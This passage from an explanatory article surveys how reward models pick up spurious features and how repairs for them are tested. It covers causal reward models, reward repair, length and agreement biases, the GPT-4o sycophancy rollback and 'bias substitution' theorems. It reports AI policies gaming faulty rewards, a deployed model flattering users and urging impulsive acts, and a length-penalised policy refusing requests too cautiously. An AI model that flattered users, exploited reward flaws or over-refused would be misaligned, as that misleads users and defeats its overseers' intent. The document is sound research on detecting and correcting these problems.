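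The method improved both reward models and policies. On mathematical problems from datasets unlike the training data, CausalRM ranked 85.6 per cent of answer pairs correctly, compared with 83.0 per cent for an ordinary reward model. Policies trained with CausalRM gave the right final answer to 89.6 per cent of such problems, compared with 83.1 per cent for policies trained with the ordinary reward model.

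In another experiment, the spurious feature was the opening phrase "Sure, here is the response:". The researchers added it to 80 per cent of the preferred answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones in training, and to 30 per cent of both in the test. On test data from the same source as the training data, an ordinary reward model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than one trained without the phrase. CausalRM lost only 1.7 points. InfoRM, an earlier method with a bottleneck but no separate non-causal part, lost 4.0 points, so the bottleneck may account for much of the protection. But a bottleneck was not enough in every test. On familiar kinds of mathematical problems, policies trained with InfoRM were right only 48.0 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8 per cent for the ordinary reward model and 74.0 per cent for CausalRM.

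CausalRM's training objective doesn't distinguish a cause from a reliable correlate. The brake light predicts people's preferences, so training would remove it from the non-causal part, where the auxiliary network could use it, and keep it in the causal part, where it helps to predict preferences. The bottleneck might even make the light more likely to be kept than the pedestrian, since a lamp with two states takes less information to represent.

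Guaranteeing that training finds the right features requires further assumptions. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives such a guarantee for data in which every answer has a label for the spurious attribute, such as whether it contains a particular phrase. The paper defines non-spurious features as those that are statistically independent of this label. It proves that a model can recover them, up to a reversible transformation, if the label takes at least two values and all the other features depend on it strongly enough.

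This definition works poorly in the brake-indicator example. If the label records whether the brake light is on, the hazard is not independent of the label in ordinary recordings, so the method would discard the hazard along with the light. The guarantee would become useful if engineers switched the light on and off at random, but using the light would then do little to improve an ordinary fit anyway.

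Ng and colleagues also prove a result for data without such a label. If several labellers each judge by a weighted sum of some of the features, a model can recover the features that all of them use. These are exactly the causal features if every labeller uses all the causal features and no spurious feature influences everyone. For example, if one labeller likes a lit indicator and another likes sunny weather, but both care about pedestrians, only the pedestrians are common to both. If all the labellers like a lit indicator, the method cannot distinguish it from a causal feature. The proof also requires the features to vary separately to some extent, so it does not apply when the light and the hazard always coincide.

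The experiments tested the version with labels. In one, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and the test sets varied this link. In the worst test set, the new method classified 60 per cent of reviews correctly, compared with 31 per cent for an ordinary reward model. In a similar experiment with a planted phrase of agreement, the figures were 63 and 47 per cent. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the method prevented the worst failures but was not much better than chance.

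### Repairing the reward after the policy has acted

A policy trained on a faulty reward produces the situations that the original recordings lacked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this in the repair method mentioned earlier, published in October 2025. They start from a hand-written reward, but engineers could apply the same steps to a learned one.

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and runs it alongside a reference policy, such as an older controller. People compare pairs of trajectories, one from each policy. A neural network then learns a correction that depends on the state, the action and the next state, and the method adds this correction to the original reward before the next round.

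Many corrections would fit the same comparisons, since the program could raise the reward of the better trajectory or lower that of the worse one. To favour lowering, the training loss adds two penalties to the usual one for wrong predictions. The first applies to any correction to trajectories that the original reward already ranked correctly, and the second to any correction to the preferred trajectory in pairs that it ranked wrongly. This suits an original reward whose main fault is that it is too high for bad behaviour. The extra penalties shrink from round to round, so the method can still make other corrections if the main fault is different.

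For the brake-indicator reward, the method would compare a policy that brakes constantly with a competent driver. Over 100 steps of the earlier example, the faulty reward gives constant braking 100 points and the driver 9, but people would prefer the driver. Both brake for a hazard with the light on, so the loss discourages changing the reward for that behavior. Only the constant-braking policy brakes on a clear road, for 90 steps. Lowering the reward for each of those steps by slightly more than 1 point would put the driver ahead.

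On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method matched or outperformed learning a reward from scratch and other ways of repairing a reward, and it needed far fewer comparisons to reach good performance. In these experiments, a program generated the preferences from the true reward using the Bradley–Terry model. They also prove that if the environment has finitely many states and the total true reward is a weighted sum of known features, a variant of the method with additional exploration loses no more reward during learning, up to a constant factor, than an earlier method that learns from scratch.

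For the car, the method needs a realistic simulator or a closed track, because the faulty policy has to drive. It also needs a reference policy that behaves differently enough to reveal the fault. The correction can also introduce a new spurious feature. A car that brakes constantly soon stands still, so penalising standing still would fit the comparison as well as penalising braking on a clear road. The next policy might then fail to wait at red lights, and people could correct this only if the test route included a red light.

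## Language models: length, agreement and the effect of penalising one feature

When a reward model judges text, several features can be spurious in the same way as the brake indicator. Good answers in the training data tend to be long, agree with the user, sound confident and be neatly formatted, so a reward model can learn to reward these features in themselves. The features are also correlated with one another, so correcting for one can change how a policy uses the others.

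### How strong the preferences are

People lean only slightly towards longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Findeis and colleagues that a rule favouring the longer answer reproduces about 57 per cent of human choices in each of two large datasets, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a bonus of ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28, for the longer answer. Some of this bonus may be deserved, because longer answers are sometimes better.

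Current reward models differ in how much they reward length. Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt and correlated reward with length within each set. On general instructions, the correlation was 0.168 for a model from 2023 and between 0.065 and 0.134 for three newer ones, while a fourth gave slightly higher rewards to shorter answers. On school mathematics problems, the older model's correlation was 0.297, and the newer models' correlations were all within about 0.03 of zero.

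Fein and colleagues found that reward models are also sensitive to confidence, often giving a correct answer a lower score when it expresses doubt. Hedging adds words, so confidence and length are linked.

Length is also linked to agreement. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom the community judged to have behaved badly. Answers that endorsed the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter than answers that did not, after allowing for differences between models and posts. The same models also gave separate one-word verdicts, and agreement in these verdicts had no reliable association with the length of the longer answers.

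Tests that rewrite answers to change one feature therefore have to keep the other features constant. The test for vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), for example, compares vague and concrete versions of an answer that are roughly the same length.

### What reward models memorise

A reward model can also pick up traces of how researchers collected its data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such traces by comparing models that had trained on a given comparison with models that had not. For each comparison they calculated

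memorisation = P(correct choice | comparison in training) − P(correct choice | comparison held out),

where each P is an average over several reward models. Suppose a person preferred a one-word answer to a long paragraph. If the models give that choice a probability of 0.9 after training on it and 0.3 otherwise, its memorisation score is 0.6. A high score suggests that the models had to learn the comparison as an exception to their general rules.

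For each of two datasets, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on different subsets, so that each comparison was used to train 20 models and withheld from five. They described the answers with 84 automatically labelled features, such as length, politeness and refusal, and added the datasets' information about users and conversations. A small network that predicted the memorisation scores from these descriptions explained 39 per cent of the variation in one dataset and 33 per cent in the other.

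In the first dataset, PRISM, 21 language models had written the answers, and the strongest predictor was which model had written which answer. The reward models were not given the language models' names but could detect their styles, which play the same role here as the brake light. They scored some language models' answers higher than others', broadly in line with people's preferences. On choices they had not trained on, the reward models' predictions were much worse than usual when the person had chosen an answer from one of the less popular language models.

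In the second dataset, COMMUNITY, one model wrote all the answers to a given prompt, so authorship could not help predict which answer a user preferred, but information about the users could. The reward models did badly on held-out users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment meant to include more such people. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics, and conclude that the models had memorised a trait specific to how users were recruited. But education and recruitment wave almost coincide in these data, so the result could also reflect real differences in taste between users with more and less education.

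Length and compliance behaved more like general rules. The reward models predicted that the longer, more complex or more compliant answer would win, and they had to memorise cases in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal. Features related to sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) contributed little overall. One such feature, accepting the user's framing without question, made held-out predictions worse when only the preferred answer showed it, so these models did not seem to score such answers higher by default.

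The models also used much of their memory for easy comparisons. In PRISM, users rated the answers, and training on a comparison helped most when the ratings were far apart. Widening the gap between the model's scores on such a comparison lowers the training loss but teaches the model little about answers with similar ratings.

These findings are associations, and the individual scores are noisy because each held-out comparison had only five models. The main reward models were small, with about one billion parameters, although a reduced experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The practical advice from Verhoeven and colleagues does not depend on the exact scores. They recommend holding out whole groups of users or whole answering models, because a reward model can otherwise do well on the test data by recognising users and answering models from its training data.

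### The GPT-4o update

Excessive agreement has also appeared in a deployed product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

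The usual checks did not stop the release. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' response. The user trial measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new signal had rewarded and was unlikely to reveal that approval was a poor guide to quality.

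The case does not show that the thumbs signal alone caused the problem. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment", says that each change may have contributed, and gives no measurements of their separate effects. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Agreement can also increase without any reward. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which five models trained to imitate warmer conversations became about 40 per cent more likely to affirm users' false beliefs.

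### When the feature carries information

The brake-indicator analogy fits text less well than driving. Once a reward model takes the pedestrian into account, the brake light adds no useful information, so it can be removed without harm. But an answer's length can matter in its own right, because explaining how to file a tax return takes more words than naming the capital of France. Agreement is also appropriate when the user is right, and so is confidence when the answer is correct.

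Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are known. Length is often not spurious by this definition, since a longer answer may cover more of the question. Lamparth and colleagues cite Bu and colleagues, who tested two ways of making a reward model less dependent on length: balancing the lengths in the training data and separating length from content inside the model. Both methods reduced the correlation between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

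A reward for length can therefore be partly justified. If a reward model adds 3 points per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and the extra content is worth 1 point, a penalty of 2 points per 100 tokens would correct the error. A penalty of 3 would also remove the justified part, and a larger one would penalise content that people want.

### An experiment with a length penalty

To see what else changes when engineers penalise length, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on the scores of a larger reward model from the Skywork family. They subtracted a penalty for every token:

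new reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100.

With λ at 8, an answer 34 tokens shorter gains 2.72 points. The researchers did four training runs at each penalty (0, 4 and 8), with the same reward model and 600 training steps throughout. They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, and asked for a probability that each answer was correct. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

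| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence ranks right above wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

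The calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The row below it gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing would give 0.5.

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and more often wrong on TriviaQA. Training without a penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy much, so the penalty must be responsible. MMLU accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the policy kept its general knowledge. The penalty also did not significantly change how often the policy abandoned an answer when a user questioned it.

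Lamparth and colleagues call it bias substitution when the repair reduces one bias and the policy exploits another feature instead. But overconfidence grew mostly because accuracy fell. The gap between average confidence and accuracy rose by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, and lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that rise. The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain. At the highest penalty, the 95 per cent interval for accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and since each run answered 1,000 questions, most of that width must come from differences between the four runs.

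The cause of the lower accuracy is less clear. The researchers did not test whether the reward model scored the trained policy's answers higher for stated confidence. They also did not measure whether the penalty made the policy decline to answer more often, though they think this unlikely. A penalty on every token might also discourage text that helps the policy reach the right answer, which would lower accuracy even if stated confidence had no effect on the reward model's scores. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

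A policy trained with a length penalty does not always become overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues point to an experiment by Miao and colleagues, who used the same form of penalty with different models. Their policy's answers also got worse late in training, but its remaining fault was refusing requests too cautiously. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not measure them against a policy trained without the penalty.

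### How a repair shifts the policy to another feature

Suppose engineers mask the dashboard light in every recording and refit the driving reward, but the camera can still see the brake pedal. The pedal was down almost whenever the light was on, so the new fit can give the pedal's position the weight that the light used to have. Switching the light on and off in test images then leaves the reward unchanged, so the repair seems to have worked. On the road, the car can still earn reward by holding the pedal down. The drone policy described earlier made a similar switch when it could no longer see its last command.

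A length penalty can have such an effect even though nobody refits the reward model. Suppose a policy could add a 25-token caveat to an answer, and the reward model subtracts 0.5 points because the caveat sounds unsure but adds 0.7 for the extra content. The caveat gains 0.2 points, so training favours it. With λ at 8, the length penalty subtracts another 2 points, so training removes the caveat. The policy now sounds more confident, although the reward model still scores confidence the same way.

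A length penalty subtracts the same number of points per token for a useful caveat as for an unnecessary one. Its effect depends on what the policy can most easily cut, and therefore on how length varies with confidence, correctness and other features in the answers the policy tends to write. These relationships may be quite different in test answers written by other models.

### Why a fixed test set cannot certify the repair

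Lamparth and colleagues formalise this dependence on the policy in two theorems. They compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the repaired reward, and classify the repair by the change in average true reward and the change in the average of each spurious feature that the repair did not target.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
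|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The first theorem states that no score computed on an audit set (a fixed collection of answers used for testing) can always distinguish a successful repair from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the audit includes the true reward of every answer.

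The proof constructs four cases that look identical in the audit. Each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a degree of correctness, all measured on scales with mean 0 and variance 1. (The paper numbers these features instead of naming them.) The true reward is correctness alone. The learned reward is

length + confidence + correctness,

and the repair removes length from the sum. In the audit set, the three features are independent. In the answers of the original language model, from which training starts, length may be correlated with the other two.

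Training with a KL penalty of strength β shifts the average of each feature by 1/β times the sum of its covariances with the features in the reward. Let β be 1, and let a and b be the correlations of length with confidence and with correctness, respectively. Confidence and correctness are uncorrelated. Training on the original reward raises average confidence by 1 + a and average correctness by 1 + b. After the repair, both rise by 1. The repair therefore changes average confidence by −a and the average true reward by −b.

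| a | b | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows have the same audit set, learned reward, repair and true reward, so any score calculated from these, such as ranking accuracy or correlation with the true reward, must also be the same. Adding test answers or features to the audit wouldn't change this, because the rows differ only in the language model that the engineers train afterwards.

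The labels count a change in confidence in either direction, which is broader than the word "substitution" suggests. Confidence falls in the third row, but it would rise if a were −0.5, as it did in the length experiment. The true reward falls by the same amount however confidence changes, because the loss comes entirely from the link between length and correctness. The theorem shows that an audit can miss a harmful repair, but not that the shift in confidence caused the harm.

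It also requires the audit answers to differ from those of the model that the engineers train. If the audit answers are sampled from that model and β is known, the engineers can weight each answer in proportion to exp(reward/β) to estimate what the optimised policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy favours answers that are rare in the sample, which is the situation Fluri and colleagues analysed.

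By the second theorem, it is enough for engineers to train or simulate the two optimised policies, then compare their average true reward and their averages for the other spurious features. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because these quantities define the outcomes. In practice, true reward is hard to measure on new answers. Lamparth and colleagues used accuracy on factual questions as a substitute, and advise against using a judge that shares the reward model's criteria.

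Ranking tests also don't detect changes in the scale of the rewards. If a repair halves every reward, the order of the answers stays the same, and so does ranking accuracy. But halving the rewards has the same effect on the policy as doubling the KL penalty, and that alone may make the policy better or worse.

### Published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a length correction by Huang and colleagues, which fits a smooth curve of reward against length over many answers and subtracts it. Across five reward models, this lowered the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. These correlations pool answers to different prompts, but a user needs the best answer to a single question, which depends on how the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt.

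Removing the correlation between length and reward across prompts can reverse the preference between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words with rewards of 1.9 and 2.1, and another has answers of 400 and 500 words with rewards of 4.9 and 5.1. A straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.92 per 100 words, mostly because the second prompt has longer answers and higher rewards. Subtracting the line removes the correlation across the four answers, but the longer answer to each prompt, which had scored 0.2 higher than the shorter one, now scores 0.72 lower.

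Something similar happened with the real reward models. Each one chose the best of 64 answers to general instructions, both before and after the correction. The win rate below compares the two choices, adjusted for length, and 50 per cent means no change.

| Reward model | Same-prompt correlation before | Same-prompt correlation after | Win rate after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4 |
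| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2 |

All four newer models came to prefer shorter answers, and two of them chose significantly worse answers than before. But the effects on quality were small, and the model with the strongest new preference for short answers improved the most. The correlation with length after the repair was therefore a poor predictor of how the repair affected answer quality. Fein and colleagues' method, which removes a direction for length from the model's internal representation, improved the choices of four of the five models but made the Allen Institute model's choices worse, with a win rate of 46.2 per cent.

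Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases. Five of the methods lowered true reward in at least one setting, including those of Huang and Fein and their colleagues in the tests above. Another twelve works reported that the optimised policy had improved, but did not report how a stated list of other spurious features had changed. The remaining thirteen did not measure whether the policy's true reward had changed. None of the 30 measured the confidence of the optimised policy. The survey therefore found too little evidence to call any of the methods successful by the paper's standard, but it did not show that they had all failed.

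For future methods, the researchers recommend using the repaired reward to train a policy briefly or to choose the best of many answers. They advise doing this with at least two starting models and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. If the true reward falls, engineers should try weaker versions of the same repair. If one of them beats the unrepaired reward, the original repair was too strong, but if none does, it probably removed something useful.

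The same advice would apply to the methods in the previous section, such as tie training and separating causal features inside the model.

Even the fuller test covers only the features that someone has chosen to measure. Lamparth and colleagues accept that it can show only "no substitution within the measured panel". It also compares averages, so it would miss a change in which a policy becomes more confident on medical questions and equally less confident on legal ones. And because the classification treats each feature as either spurious or relevant, the test can miss a shift towards a feature that is partly both, such as length.
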